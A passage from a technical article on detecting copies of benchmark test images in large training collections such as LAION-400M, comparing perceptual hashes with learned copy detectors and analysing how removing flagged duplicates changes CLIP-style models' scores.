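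ImageNet's photographs are far more varied than X-rays, so their false-positive rate should be much lower. But the coin-flip formula doesn't give that rate, and tests on random pairs are too small to measure it. To wrongly flag fewer than 0.5% of test images in a search of 400 million hashes, the probability of a false match in each comparison must be below about 1 in 80 billion. A sample of 50 million pairs is over a thousand times too small to detect errors that rare.

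### From flagged pictures to true copies

An overlap rate mixes two kinds of error, missed copies and false matches:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Some test images have a copy in the training data, and recall is the share of these that the check finds. The false-positive rate is the share of the other test images that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a benchmark has 50,000 pictures and 500 of them (1%) have a copy in the training data. A check with 60% recall finds 300 of these and misses 200. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 248 of the other 49,500. The observed rate is then 548 in 50,000, or 1.1%, which is close to the true rate because the misses and false positives nearly cancel. But only about 55% of the flags are correct. A researcher who deleted the flagged pictures would remove about 248 uncopied ones and leave 200 copied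 ones in the benchmark.

False matches distort the observed rate more when copies are rare. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a true rate of 0.1%, the observed rate would be 0.56%, and only about 11% of the flags would be real. The false-positive rate also rises with the size of the training collection, because each test picture is compared with more training pictures. Two collections can therefore have different observed rates at the same radius even if they contain the same test pictures.

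If recall and the false-positive rate are known, the formula also works in reverse:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Measuring them takes manual work. *Dataset Collections* inspected 5,000 pairs of medical images by hand: 1,000 that fell within its limit of 100 bits, on a hash longer than pHash's, and 4,000 that fell outside it. The sample was spread over different distances, which matters because a purely random sample of rejected pairs would contain almost no copies. The researchers concluded that precision was high but recall was limited, so their counts probably understate the duplication.

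A researcher can also estimate recall by altering the test images, as McKeown and Buchanan did with Flickr photographs, and counting how many altered versions the check finds. This gives a separate recall for each kind of alteration. To combine these into one overall figure, the researcher has to guess how common each alteration is on the web.

### The pHash check of LAION-400M

Cherti and colleagues hashed LAION-400M and ten test sets with the original pHash library's cosine-transform method, then used exact lookup to count the test images whose hash also appeared in LAION-400M. The last column of the table converts their percentages into approximate image counts. It omits MS-COCO and Flickr30K because Cherti and colleagues tested on only part of each collection.

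| Test set | Overlap rate | Flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.02% | 510 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.35% | 135 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.80% | 1,140 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.15% | 2,575 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.40% | 30 |
| ObjectNet | 0.10% | 50, if they checked all 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02% | 2 |
| MS-COCO | 1.12% | – |
| Flickr30K | 1.30% | – |

The overlap rates largely fit where the images came from. ImageNet-V2, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, all drawn from Flickr, have rates between 1.12% and 1.35%. ImageNet, which used Flickr as a main source alongside several image search engines, has a similar rate of 1.02%. ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings came from a general image search, has the highest rate, and ImageNet-R, which includes some of the same drawings, has the second highest. ObjectNet, whose photographs crowd workers took at home, has one of the lowest.

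Cherti and colleagues also published some of the matched pairs. These include copies that were blurred, recoloured, cropped, resized or had text added, so the check caught some altered pictures. We can't tell from these examples how many it missed, but it probably missed nearly all the crops, since trimming even 5% from every side almost always changes the hash.

Two of the published pairs are false matches, both from ImageNet-Sketch. Cherti and colleagues report that most of the false matches they saw had a uniform background. ImageNet-Sketch therefore has the highest rate in the table but also one of the hardest to interpret. If recall was 60% and there were no false matches, the true rate would be 8.6%. If, at the same recall, the check wrongly flagged 4% of the uncopied drawings, the true rate would be only about 2%.

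For photographs, the table puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. False matches can't outnumber flags, so the rate on ObjectNet was at most about 0.1%. If ImageNet's photographs are no more prone to false matches than ObjectNet's, at least nine in ten of ImageNet's flags are true matches. With a recall of 60%, its true overlap rate would be between 1.5% and 1.7%. A lower recall would raise that range. ImageNet may well contain more objects on plain backgrounds than ObjectNet does, and any extra false matches from these would lower it.

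The CIFAR figures are weak evidence that those test sets are absent from LAION-400M. Shrinking a photograph to a 96-pixel thumbnail usually changes its pHash, and CIFAR pictures are smaller still. If LAION-400M contained the full-size originals of many CIFAR pictures, exact lookup would probably miss most of them.

Cherti and colleagues did not measure recall or precision (the share of flagged images that are real duplicates), and they left more elaborate detection to future work. They concluded that the duplicates are unlikely to affect results, mainly because removing the flagged images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch changed one model's accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

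That model trained on LAION-2B, but the hash check covers only LAION-400M. Cherti and colleagues note that LAION-400M is not a subset of LAION-2B, because LAION ran the same collection procedure separately for each. Some of the flagged pictures may therefore be missing from LAION-2B, which may also contain copies of other test pictures that the check could not flag. LAION-2B probably overlaps more with the test sets, because it has more than five times as many pictures.

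### Hash checks on later collections

Some dataset builders have since used perceptual hashes to remove benchmark pictures before anyone trains on the data. An early example is COYO-700M, a collection of 747 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2022) report in the *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* that they used pHash to remove duplicates of pictures in ImageNet, Flickr30K, MS-COCO and two sets of captioned web images. They don't give the number of pictures removed or a matching radius, so the card provides no overlap rate. Their list also omits ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the two test sets with the highest overlap rates in LAION-400M.

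Byeon and colleagues publish a 64-bit pHash for every picture, so anyone using the same version of pHash can check a new benchmark against the collection without downloading hundreds of millions of files. The card's sample entry has the hash c9b6a7d8469c1959 in base 16, which contains 32 ones in binary, as the median rule requires.

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model, to recognise species. Some of their training images came from sources that biology benchmarks also use, and incomplete records made it hard to trace test images to their originals. They used MD5 to find identical files, then PDQ to find training images whose 256-bit hash differed from a test image's by fewer than 10 bits.

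McKeown and Buchanan measured a median distance from the original of 2 bits for recompressed copies, 18 for thumbnails and 24 for watermarked copies, which suggests that the limit finds most recompressed copies but misses most thumbnails and watermarked copies. A much looser limit could match unrelated images, because the closest of the 50 million random pairs were only 10 bits apart.

Gu and colleagues left museum specimens out of the PDQ search because the hash is unreliable on them. They don't explain why, but their examples suggest the same problem as with X-rays. Museums mount pressed plants on sheets of one size with a printed label, and the sheet and label can fill more of the picture than the plant. They could check these pictures for leaked copies only with MD5 and whatever records existed.

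The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a different kind of index, used for Keye-VL, a model that takes both pictures and text. The developers computed a 64-bit pHash for each picture and listed the positions of the hash's 1 bits. They then used MinHash, a technique for finding sets with many members in common, to group pictures with similar lists. Within each group, they accepted pairs whose Jaccard similarity (the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either) was above 0.95.

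The developers chose this method to catch complex variations such as partial crops and local edits, but it probably rarely does. Two hashes with 32 ones each that differ in only 2 positions share 31 of the 33 positions where either has a one, so their Jaccard similarity is 31/33, or 0.94, which is below the limit. If the developers computed the similarity exactly on these lists, the search accepts little beyond identical hashes and, like exact lookup, would miss nearly all cropped pictures.

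Even so, the search found many matches in open training datasets. In Infinity OneVision, 3,459 training samples matched MMBench and 902 matched AI2D, both benchmarks of questions about images. MMInstruct-QA had 1,349 matches with MMBench and none with AI2D. These numbers can't be compared with the LAION-400M percentages, because they count training samples instead of test pictures. If a dataset uses one test picture in ten different questions, that picture adds ten to the count.

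## Learned copy detectors and why overlap rates disagree

A perceptual hash applies one fixed formula to every picture, and it fails to match copies that have been cropped, bordered or mirrored. A neural network can learn from examples which changes to ignore. Some overlap checks use a general-purpose model such as CLIP, which already produces a vector for any picture. Others use a copy detector, a network trained to give altered copies of one picture similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. Either way, the check flags a test picture if its vector and some training picture's vector have a cosine similarity above a chosen threshold.

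### Why OpenAI gave up CLIP's own vectors

When OpenAI's researchers searched CLIP's 400 million training pictures for test images, they first compared images using CLIP's own vectors. This produced many false matches, because different objects that fit the same description, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species, had almost perfect similarity. CLIP learns from captions, so training moves two photographs captioned "soccer ball on grass" towards the same point and does little to separate them.

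CLIP also missed real copies. Two versions of a finely textured picture, such as one of fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity if different algorithms had resized them. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one pixel from each small patch, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The results are almost identical for a clear sky, but on a zebra nearest-neighbour resizing can leave jagged black and white specks where bilinear resizing leaves smooth grey. Websites use different resizing software, so such copies should be common.

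### Training on synthetic copies

OpenAI's researchers then built their own detector. They had no large set of known web copies to train it on, so they made copies by applying a random mixture of cropping, zooming, stretching, shrinking and enlarging, slight rotation, JPEG compression and colour shifts to each picture. They also chose the resizing algorithm at random, which addressed the problem with fur and stripes.

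The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image model with 50 layers. For each batch of pictures, it compared every picture with the altered copy of every picture. If s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between picture i and the altered copy of picture j, the loss for picture i is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/0.07) ]

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right copy, and training raises it. CLIP also uses this kind of loss, called a contrastive loss, but learns the scaling factor instead of fixing it at 1/0.07.

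Suppose a photograph of a soccer ball has a similarity of 0.90 to its own altered copy, 0.85 to a picture of another ball, and much less to the rest of the batch. The altered copy gets a probability of 67%, and the loss is 0.40. If training lowers the similarity to the other ball to 0.50, the probability rises above 99% and the loss falls to about 0.003. This teaches the detector to separate the two pictures, which CLIP had placed close together.

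OpenAI's researchers replaced the batch normalisation in an ordinary ResNet-50 with a step that doesn't depend on the batch. Batch normalisation adjusts the values for each picture using averages over the whole batch. Those averages can contain hints about which pictures belong together, and the network could learn to use them instead of comparing the pictures. The researchers trained the network on about 30 million pictures from CLIP's own training data, in batches of 1,712.

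The alterations used in training determine which changes a detector learns to ignore. OpenAI's published list doesn't include mirror images, borders or overlaid text, so its detector wasn't trained directly on them.

By the end of training, the detector picked the right copy from a batch of pictures almost 100% of the time, but a real search covers 400 million. If it failed within a batch for only one picture in 1,000, the average test picture would have about 230 training pictures that the detector scored as more similar to it than its own altered copy. Most of these would probably belong to a few difficult test pictures, such as plain or blurry ones.

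OpenAI's researchers inspected the closest matches between CLIP's training data and each benchmark, then set a threshold for each benchmark by hand, prioritizing high precision and then maximizing recall. They found no overlap for 9 of the 35 benchmarks. The median overlap rate was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%. The rate was 12.1% for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and 21.5% for Country211, which shares its Flickr source with CLIP's training data.

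"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" treats the absence of detected overlap in nine benchmarks as evidence that its detector has a low false-positive rate. This is only partly convincing. Most of the nine contain synthetic or specialised pictures, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs, so they are weak evidence about false matches among ordinary photographs. ObjectNet, another of the nine, is better evidence because its photographs are ordinary and newer than the training data. But a researcher who sees only false matches will raise the detection threshold until they disappear, so an overlap of zero also reflects the manual inspection.

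False matches did get through in other datasets. In CIFAR-100, whose pictures are tiny, many of the supposed duplicates showed different small objects, such as birds or planes. In Kinetics-700, a collection of video clips, many were black frames between scenes, which can be identical without any test material having leaked. OpenAI's researchers judged recall to be good among the matches they inspected but had no practical way to measure it across 400 million pictures.

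### SSCD and the ISC21 winner

Researchers can now download a copy detector instead of training one. SSCD ("a self-supervised descriptor for image copy detection") is a set of models from Meta's research group. "Self-supervised" means that training needs no human labels, as with OpenAI's synthetic copies. ISC21, a detector by Yokoo, won Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge, a competition in finding altered copies, in 2021.

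*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which entrants choose training data from a shared pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and standard software trains a CLIP model on each selection. To keep test pictures out of the pool, the organisers used the ISC21 winner to remove every picture whose similarity to a picture in one of their test sets exceeded 0.604169.

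On the challenge's own data, the copy detector had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 at this threshold, meaning it found 80% of the altered copies. A small CLIP model needed a threshold of 0.96 to reach the same precision, and at that threshold it found 2% of them.

Gadre and colleagues also tested alterations that are common on the web. They mixed about 140,000 pictures from their test sets with 560,000 distractors from LAION-2B, and applied JPEG compression, mirroring, rotation, stretching and conversion to greyscale. The ISC21 model did better than a larger CLIP model on every alteration except very strong stretching. At high recall, filtering with CLIP removed more than twice as much data as filtering with ISC21. Very strong stretching should hardly affect pHash, so a learned detector and a hash can miss different copies.

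The filter flagged about 2.8% of the 16.8 billion training pictures that Gadre and colleagues downloaded, or about 470 million. The 140,000 sampled test pictures were a fifth of the total, so the test sets held about 700,000 pictures, and each matched about 670 downloaded pictures on average. An average that high suggests that some test pictures also match many unrelated ones, although a few famous pictures may well have thousands of copies online. The test sets range from satellite images to slides of diseased tissue, and some of these may be as hard to tell apart as the chest X-rays that a difference hash could not distinguish.

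A loose threshold makes sense for filtering training data, because a false match removes only one training picture out of billions, while a missed copy leaves a test picture in the pool. The same threshold is a poor choice for estimating how much of a benchmark has leaked, because the false matches would be counted as leaks.

### The same data under two methods

Two groups searched LAION-400M for images from the same benchmarks, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Cherti and colleagues looked for identical pHashes. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used embedding similarity, which compares the CLIP vectors of two pictures, and counted a test picture as duplicated if any LAION picture lay within a distance of 0.05.

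| Test set | Identical pHash | CLIP vectors, count | CLIP vectors, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 1.02% | 70 of 50,000 | 0.14% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.35% | 24 of 10,000 | 0.24% |
| ImageNet-R | 3.80% | 297 of 30,000 | 0.99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.15% | 1,553 of 50,889 | 3.05% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.40% | 5 of 7,500 | 0.07% |
| ObjectNet | 0.10% | 0 of 18,574 | 0% |

pHash gave the higher rate for every test set, by a factor of about seven for ImageNet validation, even though exact lookup misses many altered copies. The data were not quite identical. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had only 377 million pictures, because some links were missing or broken. That is about 9% fewer than the 413 million pairs in LAION's list, which is far too small a loss to explain a sevenfold difference.

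The threshold is a more likely cause. If "distance" means one minus the cosine similarity, a common convention, a match needs a similarity of at least 0.95, close to the 0.96 at which Gadre and colleagues detected only 2% of altered copies with their CLIP model. Recall on LAION could be much higher than 2%, because the challenge's copies may be harder to recognise than typical web copies and the two groups used different CLIP models, but it was probably still low. If "distance" instead means the straight-line distance between two vectors of length one, a match needs a similarity of almost 0.999.

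The choice of threshold also explains why the counts are low even though OpenAI complained that CLIP produced too many matches. With a loose threshold, CLIP's vectors match images of different soccer balls. Raising the threshold removes those false matches but also misses resized or compressed copies.

False matches by pHash could explain part of the gap, but probably not for photographs. pHash's false-positive rate on ObjectNet was at most about 0.1%, and the gap for ImageNet validation is nearly nine times as large. Drawings are harder to judge. pHash makes more mistakes on plain backgrounds, which should widen the gap for ImageNet-Sketch, yet the gap there is the narrowest, at a factor of 1.7. This may be because ImageNet-Sketch contains flipped drawings. pHash misses these, but flipping probably changes CLIP's vectors very little. CLIP may also mistake different drawings of the same object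 in the same style for copies.

The two methods do agree on the order of the test sets, with ImageNet-Sketch first, followed by ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet validation, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Two methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same order by accident, so the ranking is better supported than any single percentage in the table.

### ImageNet against itself

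Some of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures also have near-duplicates in its own training set of about 1.28 million pictures, and three groups have counted them. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) reported 890, or 1.78%, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. The Google team behind BiT (Big Transfer), a family of image classifiers, found 879. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 1,336, or 2.67%, using the same CLIP vectors and threshold as for LAION-400M.

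The first two counts differ by only 11 pictures, but this agreement is limited confirmation because Sun and colleagues also worked at Google and the two teams may have used related software. The CLIP count of 1,336 is about 50% higher than the count of 890, so it includes at least 446 pictures that the lower count does not. Some of these may be real copies that the other methods missed. Others may be different photographs of the same scene, which embedding similarity tends to treat as duplicates and a stricter definition would exclude.

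CLIP's vectors therefore gave the lowest count on one training set and the highest on another. This may be because the two sets contain different kinds of copies. ImageNet's training and validation pictures came from the same collection process, so copies shared between them may be nearly identical and would match even under a strict threshold. LAION's copies come from many websites, which resize and compress pictures in their own ways. No fixed correction factor can convert one method's rate into another's, because each method's recall depends on how the copies were altered.

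Big Transfer (BiT) also searched three training sets for images from the same benchmarks. The last column is the ordinary ImageNet training set. ImageNet-21k is the larger collection it comes from, and JFT-300M is an internal Google collection of 300 million images.

| Test set | Pictures | Duplicates in JFT-300M | In ImageNet-21k | In ImageNet training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 6,470 | 3,834 | 879 |
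| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 435 | 687 | 82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 491 | 890 | 136 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 3,669 | 600 | 80 | 58 |
| Oxford Flowers | 6,149 | 412 | 335 | 0 |

These differences are more likely to be real, since one team produced all the counts. JFT-300M contains near-duplicates of about 13% of ImageNet's validation pictures. According to Sun and colleagues, JFT-300M derives from the data behind Google's image search, and ImageNet's makers found many of their pictures through image search engines. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table, because both CIFAR sets overlap more with ImageNet-21k than with the much larger JFT-300M.

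To train its largest model, the BiT team removed every image in JFT-300M that matched one in any of its test sets, fewer than 50,000 images or under 0.02% of the collection. The DataComp filter flagged a share of its pool more than 150 times as large. The gap may be partly because DataComp's pool came from a raw web crawl, where one picture can appear many times, and because its test sets were different. DataComp's threshold may also have produced many more false matches, and a later study that inspected the matches by hand gives some idea of how many.

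### Checking the candidates by hand

In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained CAFT, a model that matches pictures with long captions, on 30 million image-text pairs. They searched the training data for copies of 25,417 test pictures, using the same detector and threshold as DataComp. They inspected the 1,195 candidate pairs this search returned and confirmed 15 test pictures as copies, an overlap rate of 0.06%.

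Without the inspection, they could have reported an overlap rate of up to 4.7%, if every pair involved a different test picture. Only about one candidate in 80 led to a confirmed copy, although the same detector had a precision of 0.9 at the same threshold on the challenge's data.

The detector may have performed as well as it did in the competition. Comparing 25,417 test pictures with 30 million training pictures takes about 760 billion comparisons, so roughly 1,180 false matches is a rate of about one in 650 million. True copies were even rarer, so precision measured in a competition, where the organisers plant many copies, doesn't apply to a benchmark with almost none.

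At the same error rate, comparing 700,000 test pictures with 16.8 billion others would give about 18 million false pairs, or around 0.1% of the download, far fewer than DataComp's 470 million flags. The rest must be real copies or false matches from test sets on which the detector performs much worse than on Woo and colleagues' photographs. Nobody has published a manual review that would separate the two.

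Inspection removes false matches but can't recover copies the detector missed. If recall was 0.8, as on the challenge's data, Woo and colleagues' test sets would contain about 19 copies instead of 15. The missed copies hardly matter here, but without inspection, the false matches would have made the reported rate almost 80 times as high.

### A benchmark that mostly overlapped

A very high overlap rate doesn't always mean the threshold is bad. In *ViCLIP-OT*, Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026) trained a model to match pictures with Vietnamese captions. They used UIT-OpenViIC, a dataset of pictures collected from Google and Bing with Vietnamese search terms. They planned to test the model on KTVIC, a separate set of photographs of daily life in Vietnam, and on Crossmodal-3600, a set of photographs from around the world.

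At a threshold of 0.8, SSCD flagged 401 of KTVIC's 558 test pictures (71.9%) and 2,464 of its 3,769 training pictures. The collection searched for matches had only 9,088 pictures, tens of thousands of times fewer than LAION-400M.

Tran and colleagues describe no manual review, so the exact figure is uncertain. But most of the KTVIC matches are probably real, because the same search flagged none of the 3,600 pictures in Crossmodal-3600. About 100 of those pictures come from places where people speak Vietnamese, and SSCD should have flagged some of them if it routinely confused different Vietnamese scenes. A common source likely explains the KTVIC matches, since KTVIC took its pictures from UIT-EVJVQA, an older Vietnamese dataset whose name suggests that it comes from the same institution as UIT-OpenViIC.

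Removing the flagged pictures left 157 for testing. Tran and colleagues considered this too few, so they added the 1,305 unflagged pictures from KTVIC's training set, which their model had not been trained on.

### Reading an overlap rate

These studies use similarity thresholds of 0.604 for the ISC21 model, 0.8 for SSCD and 0.95 for CLIP. The networks score similarity on different scales, so a higher threshold isn't necessarily stricter, and a reader can't tell what counted as a copy from the threshold alone.

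An overlap rate on its own is the share of pictures that some procedure flagged. If someone has inspected the flagged pictures and discarded the false matches, the rate is a minimum, because the detector may have missed other copies. Without inspection, the true rate could be higher or lower. ImageNet's validation set has a rate of 1.02% or 0.14% against LAION-400M, depending on the method. Woo and colleagues' test sets could have had a rate of 4.7% or 0.06%, depending on whether anyone inspected the matches. A rate of zero could mean that there were no copies, that the threshold was too strict, or that a researcher had raised the threshold until no false matches remained.

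## Removing duplicates from the test set and scoring again

An overlap check, though imperfect, gives a researcher a list of flagged test pictures. The easiest way to use the list is test-side removal, which means dropping the flagged pictures and scoring the same model on the rest. This requires no new training, and a researcher who kept the model's answers doesn't have to run the model again. Researchers at Google and OpenAI have done this, and the score has usually moved by a few tenths of a percentage point or less. The change is small largely because a small group of pictures can't move an average very far.

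### How far a score can fall

Let o be the overlap rate, and let A_overlap and A_clean be the model's accuracy on the overlap subset (the flagged pictures) and the clean subset (the others). The accuracy on the full test set is the weighted average of the two:

A_all = o · A_overlap + (1 − o) · A_clean

Subtracting A_clean from both sides gives

A_all − A_clean = o · (A_overlap − A_clean)

Removing the flagged pictures lowers a model's score by the flagged share of the benchmark multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy on the flagged pictures and on the others. Suppose a check flags 1,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 pictures, and a model labels 85% of the flagged pictures and 75% of the others correctly. The model scores 76% on the full benchmark and 75% without the flagged pictures. This 1-point drop is 10% of the 10-point gap.

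Accuracy on the flagged pictures can't exceed 100%, so the overlap rate limits how far the score can fall when they are removed. Cherti and colleagues trained a large CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, that scores 77.95% on ImageNet, and their hash check flagged 1.02% of ImageNet's pictures. If the model labelled every flagged picture correctly, removing them would lower its score to 77.72%, a fall of 0.23 points at most. That is about a sixth of what CLIP gained on ImageNet from putting "A photo of a" before each class name. If the model got every flagged picture wrong, removing them would raise its score by 0.80 points.

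Cherti and colleagues re-scored the model only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two test sets with the most overlap. The table compares the largest possible fall in accuracy, calculated from their figures, with the change they measured.

| Test set | Full score | Overlap rate | Largest possible fall | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.95% | 1.02% | 0.23 points | – |
| ImageNet-R | 89.32% | 3.80% | 0.42 points | fell by 0.11 |
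| ImageNet-Sketch | 66.57% | 5.15% | 1.8 points | rose by 0.02 |

If an overlap check finds 100 real copies and also flags 100 ordinary pictures by mistake, the overlap rate doubles and the gap halves, so the fall stays about the same. Missed copies do reduce the fall. A check with 60% recall leaves 40% of the copied pictures in the clean subset, so the measured fall is only about 60% of what a perfect check would find. Radford and colleagues warn that false positives would make contamination look less harmful than it is, which is true of the gap but true of the fall only if the wrongly flagged pictures are harder than average.

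### The fall and the effect of the copies

The score can fall when the duplicates are removed even if the copies in the training data never raised it. In the example above, the model labelled 85% of the 1,000 flagged pictures correctly. If it would also have got 85% when trained without the copies, they had no effect, and the flagged pictures are simply easier than the others. If it would have got 75%, the copies raised the full score by 1 point, the same as the fall. If it would have got 65%, they raised the score by 2 points, twice the fall.

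Writing A_unseen for the accuracy the model would have had on the flagged pictures without the copies, the gap splits into two parts:

A_overlap − A_clean = (A_overlap − A_unseen) + (A_unseen − A_clean)

Removing the flagged pictures from the test set and scoring again measures only the sum of two effects, the effect of the copies in the training data and the difference in difficulty between the flagged pictures and the rest. These effects can cancel. If the flagged pictures are 10 points harder than the others and the copies add 10 points to accuracy on them, the score doesn't change.

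The flagged pictures may differ in difficulty from the rest of the test set. Websites probably copy clear, attractive photographs more often than confusing ones, which would make the flagged pictures easier. Hash checks also tend to flag pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds by mistake, and those could be easier or harder than average.

Removing the flagged pictures from ImageNet can lower the model's score by at most 0.23 points, but the copies in the training data could have raised it by more. If the model would have got every flagged picture wrong without the copies, they could account for as much as 1.02 points of its score. This is very unlikely, since it gets about 78% of the other pictures right. The 1.02-point limit follows from the overlap rate alone and doesn't cover copies that the check missed.

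### OpenCLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Cherti and colleagues published the overlap rates and the scores before and after removal. The accuracy on the flagged pictures and the sampling errors below are calculated from those figures.

Removing the flagged pictures lowered the ImageNet-R score from 89.32% to 89.21%. Dividing this 0.11-point drop by the overlap rate of 3.80% gives an accuracy 2.9 points higher on the flagged pictures than on the clean subset. The model therefore labelled about 92% of the flagged pictures correctly, or about 1,050 of 1,140, which is about 33 more than it would have at its accuracy on the clean subset. Because the published scores are rounded, the difference in accuracy could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.2 points.

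The gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 4.5 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the calculation treats the pictures as independent, and ImageNet-R may contain several versions of one drawing. The model probably does better on the flagged pictures, but it is unclear whether this is because it has memorized them or because they are easier. One way to find out would be to take a model trained on other data and score it on the same 1,140 pictures, but Cherti and colleagues re-scored only this model.

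Removing the 2,575 flagged drawings from ImageNet-Sketch raised the score from 66.57% to 66.59%, which implies an accuracy of about 66.2% on those drawings, 0.4 points below the rest. The standard error is about 1 point, so the result is compatible with accuracy on the flagged drawings being anywhere from 2.3 points lower to 1.5 points higher than on the rest. Even at the ends of that range, removing them would change the full score by only about 0.1 points.

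This is weak evidence about how real copies affect accuracy, because many of the flagged drawings in ImageNet-Sketch may not have copies in the training data. If only a quarter of them did, a 6-point advantage on those would average out to 1.5 points over all the flagged drawings, which is within the sampling error.

Cherti and colleagues suggest that the duplicates matter little because the training data are large and diverse. When they trained a smaller model twice with identical settings, its ImageNet accuracy differed by around 0.1 points, which is about the size of the fall on ImageNet-R. But the larger model was trained on LAION-2B, and the hash check covered only LAION-400M, so the "clean" subsets may contain pictures the model had seen.

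### OpenAI's analysis of 35 datasets

Radford and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2021. They used their copy detector to split each of 35 datasets into overlap and clean subsets, and scored RN50x64, the largest of their ResNet-based CLIP models, on each subset and on the full dataset. Their main measure was the full score minus the clean score, which they treated as an estimate of how much contamination inflated the full score.

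Because the overlap subsets were often small, they also ran a binomial test on each. It assumes that the model's true accuracy is the same on the flagged pictures as on the clean ones, and computes the probability of getting at least as many flagged pictures right by chance as the model did. For OpenCLIP's result on ImageNet-R, that probability is about one in a thousand. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only cases where the model does better on the flagged pictures.

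As a further check, they computed a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for the accuracy on each overlap subset. This is the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also works for small samples.

The detector found overlap in 26 of the 35 datasets. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of those 26 would show a significant result even if duplicates had no effect. The Bonferroni correction makes such false positives less likely by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which for 35 tests lowers it from 5% to about 0.14%.

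The median overlap was 2.2%, so duplicates had little effect on accuracy over the full test sets. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets, and two of those shifts were significant after the correction. Country211 had the largest overlap, at 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, where the detector flagged 12.1% of the images.

Birdsnap's test set has 2,149 pictures, of which about 260 were flagged. The gain of 0.6 points amounts to about 13 extra correct answers, which implies a gap of about 5 points between the flagged and clean pictures. With 260 pictures, the standard error on accuracy is highest at 50% accuracy, where it is 3.1 points and the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. Birdsnap's gain, the largest in the study, is therefore probably not one of the two significant ones and could be due to chance.

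The tests could detect only large gaps. In a dataset of 10,000 pictures with the median overlap of 2.2% and a clean accuracy of 75%, accuracy on the 220 flagged pictures would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so the gap would have to reach about 9 points to be significant after the correction. The test would usually miss a real advantage of 5 points on copied pictures. But even a 9-point gap would change the full score by only 0.2 points, so the study is much better evidence that overall scores are sound than that CLIP doesn't memorise test pictures.

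On some datasets, accuracy on the overlap subset differed from accuracy on the clean subset by as much as 20 points in either direction. The 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval excluded a difference of zero in five of the 35 datasets. Chance alone would rarely produce even one such case among the 26 datasets with overlap, so most of the five differences are probably real. In two of the five, the model did worse on the overlap subset. The simpler explanation is that those images were harder, though copies with misleading captions could also lower accuracy. Some of the gains could likewise come from overlapping images being easier.

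Kinetics-700 is a clear example. The model's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlap subset, which contains many black frames, and nobody can identify an action from a black frame. In the formula above, A_unseen was very low, and any gain from the copies was too small to see. CIFAR-100 may have a less obvious version of the problem, because false matches between small objects could give its overlap subset a different mix of classes from the clean one. Radford and colleagues suspect that other datasets have subtler differences, which they acknowledge could hide the effects of memorisation.

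### Earlier results with JFT-300M and Instagram

Researchers were removing duplicates from test sets before CLIP, with models trained in two stages. These models first train on a very large collection of web images and are then fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labelled training set. Their scores aren't zero-shot, but copies of test images can get into the first-stage training data just as they can with CLIP.

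Sun and colleagues pretrained a model on Google's JFT-300M and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. By comparing vectors from a neural network, they found that 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images (11.1%) had near-duplicates in JFT-300M. This is more than ten times the rate found in LAION-400M using pHash, so duplicates could change the score more. Sun and colleagues also re-scored two models that had never trained on JFT-300M, one of their own and one released by Microsoft researchers.

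| Model | All 50,000 pictures | Without the 5,536 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's model, trained on ImageNet only | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Google's model, trained on ImageNet only | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Google's model, pretrained on JFT-300M | 79.2% | 79.3% |

The first two models had not seen the copies in JFT-300M, and both were about as accurate on the flagged pictures as on the rest, so the flagged pictures don't seem to be unusually easy or hard. If the copies had helped the third model, removing them should have lowered its score, but the score rose slightly. Allowing for rounding, the copies could have added about 0.1 points at most, while pretraining on JFT-300M improved the score by 1.7 points. This assumes that the flagged pictures are also of average difficulty for the third model, which is plausible because all three models share the same basic architecture and trained on the same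 ImageNet pictures.

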